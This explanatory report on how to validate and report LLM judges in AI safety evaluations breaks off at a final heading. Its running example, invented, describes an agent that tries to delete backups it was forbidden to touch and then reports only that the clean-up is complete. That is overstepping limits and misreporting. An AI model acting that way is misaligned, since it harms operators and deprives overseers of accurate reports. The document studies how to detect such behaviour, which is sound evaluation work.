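# What to report when a language model scores safety tests: agreement with human raters, sensitivity to redaction and stability across repeated runs

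## How a language model scores a safety test

A safety evaluation gives an AI model, called the tested model, a set of tasks and counts how often the model behaves unsafely. A task might ask the model to help with a crime, or give it tools and a rule that it could break. In many current evaluations, a second language model decides whether the behaviour in each case was unsafe. This second model, called an LLM judge or autograder, labels or scores the tested model's output against written criteria.

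Developers and governments both use such judges. Anthropic has used Petri, a toolbox in which a judge model scores transcripts for misaligned behaviour, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used judges in 2025 to look for cheating in its evaluations, because it had too many transcripts for people to read them all.

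Simpler automated methods are often inadequate. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe searching agents' logs for refusals using keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed clear refusals that used other words. An LLM judge given the same task reached 99% accuracy against a researcher's labels, though refusals can be labelled more objectively than much unsafe behaviour.

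### From task to published rate

In an invented example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is asked to free disk space on a company server. In the system message, which contains the agent's standing instructions, the operator forbids it to touch the backup folder. The agent deletes some old log files, then runs a command to delete last month's backups. The server returns a "permission denied" error. The agent then reports in one line that the clean-up is complete.

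The trace, the record of this run, contains the instructions, messages, visible reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Software converts the trace into text for the judge and can leave parts out. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents a tool for scanning agent logs that, by default, numbers the messages and removes system messages. Users can also exclude reasoning and tool calls. UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents the judges built into the Inspect evaluation software, which by default receive only the original prompt and the final answer, a sensible choice for question answering. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes the full trace but caps the background context at 8,000 characters.

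These settings can change the verdict on the server agent. The judge's input shows that the backups were off limits only if it includes the system message. If it includes just the request and the final report, it also lacks any evidence that the agent accessed them.

The judge then applies a rubric, the written criteria for choosing a label. The label for a failed attempt can depend on the rubric. Under the rubric in *Risky-Bench* (2026), any attempted violation is unsafe, even if it fails. Under the prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, a denied call still counts as unsafe if the operation was unauthorised or intrinsically unsafe, but an ordinary authorised call that fails does not. Both rules make the attempt on the backups unsafe, provided the judge can see the prohibition. Without the system message, the second rule favours "safe", because deleting files looks like part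 of the job. Under a rubric based only on actual damage, the trace would be safe with or without the system message.

A program then extracts a label from the judge's reply. In Meridian Labs' worked example, the reply ends with "ANSWER: yes" and the program stores the value "true". Inspect's default pattern takes the last grade in the reply, to avoid picking up a grade planted in the tested model's own text. CAISI had three reviewer models each return scores with a confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results counted detections whose average confidence was at least 5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri's judge gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and justifies each score by citing specific messages. Evaluators must choose a cut-off before they can turn scores like these into a count of unsafe traces.

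Extraction can go wrong without anyone noticing. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently wrote reasoning inconsistent with the score it returned, and they replaced it for their tests on agent traces. When a reply contains no readable verdict, Inspect marks the case as unscored and leaves it out of the metrics. This is harmless if the failures are random, but Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes refuse to analyse content at all. If they refuse most often on the worst traces, the metrics leave out the most important cases.

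The last step is to average the judge's verdicts. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, the judge labels each whole episode safe or unsafe, and the reported rate is the share of episodes labeled unsafe.

### What lies behind a rate of 6%

Suppose a language model judge scores 1,000 agent traces and flags 60 as unsafe, a raw unsafe rate of 6%. To check how accurate that rate is, the evaluator needs traces with known correct labels. Human raters therefore label a separate set of 250 traces and settle their disagreements to give each trace a reference label. The judge scores the same 250 traces. This set, labelled by both the raters and the judge, is called a calibration set. Here, "positive" always means "unsafe".

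| | Judge flags the trace | Judge passes the trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: unsafe | 40 true alarms | 10 missed | 50 |
| Reference label: safe | 10 false alarms | 190 correct passes | 200 |
| Total | 50 | 200 | 250 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe cases that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of truly safe cases that it passes, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in a set that are truly unsafe. In the calibration set it is 50 of 250, or 20%. For the 1,000 test traces it is unknown, and the purpose of the evaluation is to estimate it.

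Papers differ on which label they treat as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "correct". If "correct" stands for "safe", this judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% under their definitions, so a reader who copies the figures without swapping them will reverse the judge's two error rates.

In the bottom row of the table, the judge and the humans each label 50 traces unsafe, so the judge's overall rate is correct even though 20 of its 250 verdicts are wrong. The totals match because the judge misses 10 unsafe traces and flags 10 safe ones. At this sensitivity and specificity, the two kinds of error cancel only when 20% of traces are unsafe.

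### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. Averaging several verdicts on the same trace reduces random error but not systematic error, which recurs every time.

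Go back to the server agent, and give the judge only the request and the final report. It reads that somebody asked for disk space and that the clean-up is complete. It may well pass the trace a hundred times out of a hundred, and it would be wrong a hundred times. A cruder judge that passed everything would be just as repeatable. On the calibration set it would even agree with the humans on 200 traces of 250, or 80%, with a sensitivity of zero. (Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa would give it no credit for this.)

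Real judges show milder versions of the same problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, many of them on pairs of answers shown in both orders. A judge with no position preference should choose the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5, yet both scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect. The judges were choosing the better of two answers, so these figures do not carry over to safe-or-unsafe labels, but in either task a judge can be highly repeatable and still have a fixed bias.

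In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, since both would pass every stability test. They therefore tested seven judges with edits that should not affect the verdict, such as a change of register, and with small edits that should change it. At comparable settings, the judges held steady under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. These judges assessed whether scientific claims overreach the evidence, and a safety judge might do better or worse. In either case, a stability figure alone does not show how often a judge misses a change that matters.

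### Where the score can move

Between the task and the 6% there are seven places where a different choice, or plain chance, could have produced another number.

| Place | What can happen there |
|---|---|
| Human standard | Other raters, or clearer instructions, would give some traces a different reference label |
| Judge's errors | The judge misses unsafe traces and flags safe ones, in proportions that differ between judges |
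| What the judge is shown | Software removes the system message, reasoning or tool calls, or cuts the text short |
| Wording and format | A reworded rubric or a new layout changes the verdict on the same behaviour |
| Judge reruns | The same judge, with the same settings, scores the same trace again and changes its verdict |
| Model reruns | The tested model attempts the same task again and acts differently |
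| Task wording | A paraphrase of the task draws different behaviour from the tested model |

Sensitivity and specificity are both calculated as if the human ratings were correct, so those ratings deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found inconsistent definitions of the criteria and vague instructions to raters. If two careful raters would disagree about whether the denied deletion was unsafe, whether the judge's score on that trace counts as an error depends partly on who settled the disagreement.

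A report that mentions "five runs" may mean judge reruns or model reruns. A judge rerun scores the same trace again, so any change in the verdict comes from the judge and shows nothing about how the agent's behaviour varies. UK AISI warns that providers' default settings often leave randomness switched on, so grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. Setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero reduces the disagreement but does not always remove it. A model rerun produces a new trace, which needs its own verdict. Dubois and colleagues, for example, ran each of 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 400 traces.

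### Why safety verdicts are hard on a judge

Unsafe behaviour is usually rare, at least in models that developers are preparing to release, so false alarms can make up a large share of a judge's flags. If 20 of 1,000 traces are truly unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% finds 16 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 49 of the 980 safe traces. The evaluator then sees 65 flags, about three quarters of them false, and a raw rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. If the specificity were 96%, there would be about ten fewer false alarms and the raw rate would drop to roughly 5.5%, even though the tested model's behaviour had not changed. Evaluators therefore need a corrected rate, which allows for the judge's errors.

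The rarity of unsafe traces also makes the judge harder to check. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 250 traces would contain about five unsafe ones, too few to estimate sensitivity. Finding 50 would mean labelling about 2,500 traces. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broad scanner first to gather likely cases for human review. They also tell evaluators to sample the traces that the scanner did not flag, because its misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

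Then there is the question of which mistake is worse. A miss leaves dangerous behaviour out of the record. A false alarm costs somebody an hour of reading, or in a bad case delays a model that did nothing wrong. Overall accuracy treats the two alike. Dev and colleagues edited 16 agent transcripts so that they broke the rubric and 16 so that they complied with it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the violations and 15 of the compliant transcripts correctly; Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 14 and 12. Each was right on 26 of 32. Yet an evaluator who fears misses would want Gemini, and one short of reviewers might prefer Opus. (With 16 transcripts a side, the gap is three transcripts each way, so this illustrates the trade-off and does not rank the models.)

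The stakes are higher because developers use the results to compare models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on an automated behavioural audit. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and professional settings. Anthropic also wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its findings would inform the release of later models, although a jump in capability, not a judge's score, kept that model from general release. These documents don't show that a single verdict settled a launch, but they do give the people who decide comparisons between models. A modest shift in a judge's errors could create or hide a difference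 as small as a "slight regression".

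## What existing standards ask for, and how to describe the judge

A reader who wants to check the 6% needs to know which model gave the verdicts, what text it read and whether anyone compared its verdicts with human ones. Published evaluations often leave this out. Dev and colleagues note that evaluators rarely measure the reliability of a judge's model, rubric and prompt template, or report it with their results. Several bodies have written guidance since 2025, but most of it concerns tests of what a model *can* do, so evaluators have to adapt it to test what an agent *tends* to do.

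### Three criteria for a model-graded test

The most specific rules on judges come from a standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models, after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and meeting the stated minimum earns half a point. Three of the criteria apply when a language model does the grading.

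| Subject | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model | The report names the base model | It also states whether anyone fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, and describes the changes |
| Grading process | The report outlines the rubric, the instructions and how the judge assessed answers | It also includes an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and states whether the judge scored each answer more than once and how the scores were combined |
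| Validation | The report states whether the evaluators compared the judge with human experts, with another judge or with nothing, and gives the number and qualifications of any experts | It also gives an agreement statistic and states whether the comparison covered the whole test or a subset. If there was no validation, a brief explanation earns full credit |

The last provision can produce odd scores. An evaluator could name an unmodified judge, print the prompt, state that the judge gave one verdict per answer, and explain that human labelling was too expensive. That report would score three out of three. A second evaluator could supply the same details, compare the judge with three experts and describe them, but forget to print the agreement figure. That report would score two and a half, even though only the second evaluator checked the judge. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that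 they grade the quality of reporting, and that a badly flawed evaluation can comply if the report lets outsiders see the flaws. A full score on these criteria is therefore not evidence that the judge is accurate.

Their model answer for the validation criterion is more demanding than the rule. Three experts with doctorates in microbiology regrade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. Rank correlation suits graded scores, but it compares only how the judge and the experts order the answers, so a judge that marked every answer one point too low could still have a perfect correlation. For labels of "safe" and "unsafe", a reader needs the two error rates.

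McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend the standard to fields such as cybersecurity without much trouble. The three criteria transfer easily to agent traces, but none expressly requires a report to state which parts of the record the judge received. This hardly matters for a short written answer, which the judge normally reads in full, but it can determine the verdict on an agent's trace.

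### Checking the judge against people

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, Japan and the United States, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. The Network tells evaluators to validate a judge's output against human judgements on a representative sample. It adds that they "may also consider" using more than one judge or rubric, computing agreement between raters, and applying statistical methods that combine a few human labels with many from a judge.

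The Network does not specify a sample size or a minimum level of agreement for a judge. Its advice to use a "representative" sample is also a problem when unsafe behaviour is rare, because the sample would contain few unsafe cases. An evaluator would learn a lot about the judge's false alarms but almost nothing about its misses.

The Network gives firmer advice on records. It wants evaluators to keep full task logs, which record what the tested model did, and full judge logs, which record how the judge assessed it. An outsider with the judge log for the server agent could check whether the judge received the instruction about the backup folder. The Network also tells evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models they compare. If a developer changed its judge between two system cards, a "slight regression" from one model to the next could come from the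 new judge.

However, the Network leaves three kinds of test out of scope that make up much of safety evaluation:

- safeguard tests, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests
- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way

The server agent test falls under two of these exclusions because it gives a model tools and measures how often the model breaks a rule. However, the Network says its practices also apply to many agentic evaluations, and it refers readers to other guidance for the complications these involve. An evaluator can reasonably use the Network's advice on judges, but should not cite its practices as a standard written for this kind of test.

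*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), gives broader advice that also covers human-scored tests. Its recommended disclosures include the judge's prompt and model version, and how far people audited the automated scores. In an example close to safety testing, a judge that counts refusals may systematically misclassify them, which biases the result, and human spot checks can catch the error.

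ISED also calls for a confidence interval on almost every result. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for 60 flags in 1,000 traces gives an interval from 4.7% to 7.6%. This interval accounts for chance variation in which traces the test produced, but it assumes every verdict is correct. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe traces would flag about 50 of 1,000 traces from an agent that never misbehaved. That 5% rate lies inside the interval, so the interval alone cannot show that the agent misbehaved.

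Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. As Lagonsin reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), the company recommends scoring the same output several times and calculating the variance, since high variance suggests an ambiguous rubric. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs in a test set are fine. Its third recommendation is to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

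According to Lagonsin, Google thinks that comparing models in this way can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. This works if the models make different mistakes. But two models that both read the server agent's trace without the system message would probably both pass it, and their agreement would give false reassurance. McCaslin and colleagues accept comparison with another judge as a form of validation, so the same caution applies to reports that meet their criterion this way.

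### The American draft and the European code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The Network was still citing the draft in July, and anyone who relies on the guide should check which version they have. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its next draft, which NIST announced in November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different measurement, how much help people get from AI beyond what they could already do.

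According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the January draft covers sensitivity to prompts, treats the number of trials per test item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and presents releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft also warns that prompt format and conditions in the task environment can shift results in ways that the statistical analysis may not capture. The Princeton researchers, who had studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, argued that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol because two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different patterns.

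These points mostly concern variation in the tested model. On judges, CAISI lists best practices for "reliable use and validation of LLM-as-a-judge" among the open questions in AI measurement, so evaluators should not expect a settled American procedure.

The European requirements are more general. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security, and the Network notes that model evaluations under it must be reproducible and internally and externally valid. A test is internally valid if its result reflects the behaviour under test rather than a fault in the set-up, and externally valid if the result carries over to real conditions. Internal validity is at risk if the judge never receives the system message, because the unsafe rate then depends on a software setting. Without a detailed description of the judge, no one else can run it to reproduce the evaluation.

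### How the documents compare

The table compares the guidance on six points. "Tested model only" means the document covers the point for the model being tested but not for the judge.

| | STREAM | The Network | ISED | NIST draft, as described by Princeton University | Google, as described by Lagonsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | Statistic, or a reason for not validating | Check on a representative sample; statistic optional | Extent of human auditing | Not mentioned | Chance-corrected statistic |
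| Uncertainty | Interval or standard error, with number of runs | Interval or standard error | Confidence interval | Variation between answers and between test items | Variance of repeated scores |
| Judge reruns | Disclosure if the judge scored more than once | Caution about judges whose output varies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Repeated scoring of the same output |
| Redaction of the trace | No criterion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
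| Format | No criterion | Tested model only | Not mentioned | Tested model only | Warning that formatting can sway the judge |
| Paraphrase | No criterion | Several rubrics, optional | Tested model only | Tested model only | Not mentioned |

*In the last two columns, "not mentioned" applies to the Princeton comment and to Lagonsin's article. The original documents may contain more.*

STREAM, the Network and ISED all call for evaluators to disclose some form of human checking, or its absence, and to report uncertainty. None of the three calls for a test of whether the verdict changes when part of the trace is missing from the judge's input. Where they discuss wording and layout, the discussion mainly concerns the tested model. But the judge is also a language model with its own prompt, so evaluators have as much reason to report how a paraphrase affects the judge as how one affects the tested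 model.

### A description that lets someone rerun the judge

With a complete description, an outsider who has the 1,000 traces should be able to set up the same judge, rescore the traces and get close to 60 flags. The description needs seven parts, shown here with invented entries for the running example.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and provider | Full dated version name; no fine-tuning; accessed through the developer's own service, 3–5 November 2026 |
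| Prompt and rubric | Complete text in an appendix, version 1.3; written using 40 practice traces, none of them from the calibration set |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature 0; medium reasoning effort; replies of up to 4,000 tokens |
| Trace as the judge receives it | System message, messages, tool calls and tool results included; agent's reasoning left out; each tool result cut after its first 2,000 characters, which affected 31 traces |
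| Parsing and retries | The last line must be "safe" or "unsafe"; up to two retries after an unreadable reply; the first readable verdict counts |
| Invalid verdicts | Human raters label every trace that still has no verdict; the report gives the number and the reasons |
| Aggregation and threshold | One verdict per trace; the unsafe rate is the share labelled "unsafe" |

A report should name the specific version of the model used as the judge, because a developer may later give the same family name to a newer version. It should also name the provider. The Network warns that companies serving the same underlying model may allow different lengths of input or run the model at different numerical precision, and that its capabilities can differ materially as a result. A judge that accepts shorter inputs could lose the end of a long trace.

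Reporting the judge's exact version does not guarantee that the model will remain available. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) identifies the possible withdrawal of the judge model as a significant operational problem and calls for documented plans for replacing it. If the evaluator has kept the judge logs, outsiders can still inspect the old verdicts after a withdrawal, though they cannot reproduce them. A replacement judge has its own error rates, so the evaluator needs to run it on the 250 labelled traces before comparing its results with the old ones.

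**Prompt and rubric.** The report should include the full text of both, with any worked examples, because a small change in a rule can change the labels for a whole class of cases. In the server agent's case, a single sentence about failed attempts may decide the label. The report should also state which traces the evaluator used while writing the prompt. The Network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and other settings on separate data from that used for the final results, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities. It is an easy mistake to make with a judge too. If the evaluator kept rewording the rubric to improve agreement with the 250 human labels, the measured sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% would probably overstate the judge's accuracy.

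Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to keep a prompt private. A rubric for a weapons test may contain dangerous details, and one for an attack on a model's safeguards may explain how the attack works. ISED distinguishes what evaluators can publish from what they can share with the developer and with trusted bodies such as governments. McCaslin and colleagues accept a redacted prompt and suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party, who would provide a statement for the report. An evaluator could follow both by publishing the rubric's structure and giving the full text to a government institute. Cost and inconvenience are weaker reasons to omit the prompt, since the evaluator already has the file.

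The **sampling and reasoning settings** include the temperature, any other control on randomness, the reasoning effort and the limit on the length of the reply. According to the Network, verdicts can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. A judge that reaches the length limit while reasoning may not give a verdict, and this is most likely on long and complicated traces.

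**The trace as the judge receives it.** The report should list what the software included, what it removed and where it cut. In the server agent's trace, the prohibition comes first and the attempt on the backups comes near the end. Cutting the end of a long trace could remove the attempt, and cutting the beginning could remove the prohibition. "Truncated to fit" would describe both, so the report should specify which end was cut. It should also give the number of affected traces so that readers can judge whether the problem is worth pursuing.

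The best evidence is an exact copy of the text sent to the judge for each trace. NFHA found that manual audits of its raw data were essential for spotting failures in prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. For example, a template might fail to insert the tool calls and leave a blank space under their heading. The judge would still return a verdict and the program would still read it, so the final rate would look normal, but anyone who opened the saved input would see the gap.

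**Aggregation and threshold.** If the judge scores each trace several times, the rule for combining the verdicts can change the result considerably. Suppose the judge flags a borderline trace 30% of the time and repeated verdicts are independent. With three verdicts, a majority rule flags the trace about 22% of the time, while a rule that counts any single flag does so about 66% of the time. An evaluator worried about misses might prefer the second rule, although it produces more false alarms. In an example with graded scores from McCaslin and colleagues, the judge scores each question five times and the evaluator takes the median.

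Numerical scores also need a cut-off. Readers should know whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the results, because an evaluator who chooses it afterwards can often pick one that gives the unsafe rate they want. McCaslin and colleagues require a similar disclosure elsewhere in their standard, where a report earns full credit only if it states whether the evaluators decided before or after the test which scores would indicate a dangerous capability.

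### When the judge gives no verdict

Some of the judge's replies contain no usable label. The judge may refuse to discuss the trace, run out of space or write something the program cannot read. Retries recover some of these verdicts, but they should follow a fixed rule. If an evaluator sends the failures to a different model, the labels for those traces have that model's error rates, and the report should identify them separately.

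Suppose 40 of the 1,000 traces in the running example still have no verdict after the retries. The judge has flagged 60 and passed 900. Leaving aside its errors on those 960 traces, the evaluator could report any of the following rates.

| Treatment of the 40 traces | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 60 of 1,000 | 6.0% |
| Drop them | 60 of 960 | 6.25% |
| Have people label them, and find 24 unsafe | 84 of 1,000 | 8.4% |
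| Count them as unsafe | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% |

Dropping the 40 traces changes the rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, but it assumes that they are unsafe about as often as the rest. That assumption is wrong if the judge refuses most often on the worst material. In the third row, 60% of the dropped traces were unsafe.

The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the judge returns readable verdicts on all 1,000 of a second model's traces and flags 70. If the evaluator drops invalid verdicts, the first model looks safer, at 6.25% against 7.0%. But if more than 10 of its 40 dropped traces are unsafe, it is the less safe of the two. A reader who sees only the two percentages cannot tell.

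The same problem can affect the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose the calibration set had contained 55 unsafe traces instead of 50, and the judge had flagged 40, passed 10 and refused to label 5. Dropping the refusals leaves the sensitivity at 80%, while counting them as failures to flag lowers it to about 73%. Either figure can be useful, but the evaluator must treat invalid verdicts the same way in the calibration set and the main test. Otherwise the error rates are measured on a different procedure from the one that produced the 6%.

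In this example, people can read and label all forty traces, which replaces the range of 6% to 10% with a single figure. When there are too many to read, the evaluator can label a random sample and also report the two extremes. At a minimum, a report should give the number of invalid verdicts for each tested model, separate refusals from technical failures, and state how both were counted in the rate.

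## Measuring agreement with human raters

The judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% come from comparing its output with human labels on 250 traces, so both figures depend on how people produced those labels. An evaluator who reports the figures should also report who the raters were, what they saw and how often they disagreed.

### Producing the labels

The work has six steps, and the order matters:

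1. Choose raters who are qualified to understand the traces.
2. Give them the same rubric as the judge.
3. Have them label the traces independently, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts.
4. Measure how well they agree with one another.
5. Settle the disputed cases by a rule written in advance.
6. Compare the judge with the settled labels.

To label the server agent's trace, a rater has to recognise the command that deletes the backups. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) screened raters thoroughly, though their raters scored answers against a reference answer rather than labelling traces. They recruited graduates with relevant expertise, trained them on model examples and set a pilot of 350 tasks in which reviewers checked all the work. Raters needed 80% accuracy to continue. Screening like this removes careless raters, but it can also remove people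 who read the rubric differently from whoever wrote the answer key. Agreement among the remaining raters may then be higher than among qualified people in general.

If the raters and the judge use different rubrics, their disagreement may only reflect that difference. Chehbouni and colleagues found this problem in studies that tested judges on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100 for their judges, and one used its own definition of fluency.

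The raters should see the complete trace, even if the judge is given less. If they too read only the request and the final report, they would probably pass the server agent, and their agreement would count in the judge's favor even though both were wrong.

A rater who has seen the judge's verdict may lean towards it, which raises agreement without making the judge any better. The same applies to anyone who settles disputes between raters. Evaluators should report how disputes were settled, whether by majority vote, discussion or a senior rater, and how many cases were decided that way. They should calculate agreement among the raters before any discussion, because afterwards the labels are no longer independent.

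Three raters per trace are much better than one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated using human ratings to choose between judge models. Moving from one rating per item to three improved the choice more than any other change they tried. With a single rating, the decision differed from that of the whole population of raters on 30% of items.

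### Raw agreement and kappa

The judge and the reference labels match on 230 of the 250 traces (40 unsafe and 190 safe), so raw agreement is 92%. Some of those matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The humans and the judge each label 20% of the traces unsafe. If the judge flagged the same share at random, both would label 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of traces unsafe and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 68%. The observed agreement is 92%, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

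Raw agreement and kappa can give quite different impressions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a literature review, found that raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. One study in the review had raw agreement of 80% but a kappa of only 0.59.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered labels. Other kinds of rating need other statistics:

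| Ratings | Statistic that fits |
|---|---|
| Two raters; unordered labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters, with the same number for every trace | Fleiss' kappa |
| Numbers of raters that vary from trace to trace, or missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered grades, where a near miss should count for less than a wide one | Weighted kappa, or the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha |
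| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, in its absolute-agreement form |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between traces. Its absolute-agreement form is lower when a judge scores everything a point too low.

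Many papers describe their kappas using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". A paper can use these terms and still overstate its agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of harmful replies from AI counsellors, annotators who did not know the judge's predictions labelled 100 dialogues. Raw agreement with the judge was 78% to 87%, and kappa was 0.33 to 0.39. The paper describes these kappas as "fair", following the scale, but also calls the alignment strong.

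### The same judge when unsafe traces are rare

The calibration set is 20% unsafe, but the rate in the 1,000 test traces is probably much lower. The judge flagged 60 of them, which implies a true unsafe rate of about 1.3% given its error rates. The table shows agreement at that rate, using 3,000 traces so that the counts are whole numbers.

| | Calibration set | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 250 | 3,000 |
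| Truly unsafe | 50 (20%) | 40 (1.3%) |
| Unsafe traces flagged / missed | 40 / 10 | 32 / 8 |
| Safe traces flagged / passed | 10 / 190 | 148 / 2,812 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 94.8% |
| Expected agreement | 68% | 92.8% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns. Raw agreement rises because most traces are now safe and the judge is good at passing safe traces. A judge that passed every trace would reach 98.7% raw agreement. But kappa falls from "substantial" to "fair", and fewer than one in five flags are correct.

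Some papers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. In the right-hand column it would be 0.94. But the judge that passed everything would score 0.99, so AC1 alone is a poor measure of a judge meant to find rare violations.

Low kappas can also be misleading when violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares a Gemini 3 Flash judge with human labels of boundary violations by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for violations in reading files and 0.37 for instruction following. For two rare kinds of violation, tampering with the system environment and exhausting its resources, it was −0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes these values mostly to the "prevalence paradox". When almost every case is safe, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply.

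A low kappa is still informative when violations are rare. Suppose humans flag 2 of 200 traces and the judge flags 2 different ones. Raw agreement is 98%, but kappa is −0.01, and the judge has missed every violation the humans found. If it had flagged the same two traces as the humans, kappa would have been 1. With only two violations to find, though, an evaluator cannot tell whether the judge consistently misses this kind of behaviour or missed these two by chance.

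No single statistic fully describes agreement, so a report should include the full two-by-two table. Readers can use the four counts to calculate sensitivity, specificity, kappa and the share of flags that are correct, and can recalculate the last two for a different base rate.

The estimates also need intervals. For the 250 traces, the 95% intervals are roughly 67% to 89% for sensitivity, 91% to 97% for specificity and 0.65 to 0.85 for kappa. These intervals assume that the traces are independent. Traces from the same task tend to resemble one another, which makes the true uncertainty larger. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole prompts to calculate its intervals.

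Each category of harm should have its own table. The average kappa in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* is 0.30, which describes the judge's performance on neither the frequent violations nor the rare ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but on single criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Separate tables require more labels. If the 50 unsafe traces were split evenly among five categories and the judge caught 8 of the 10 in one category, the interval for its sensitivity in that category would run from 49% to 94%.

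### Which traces to label

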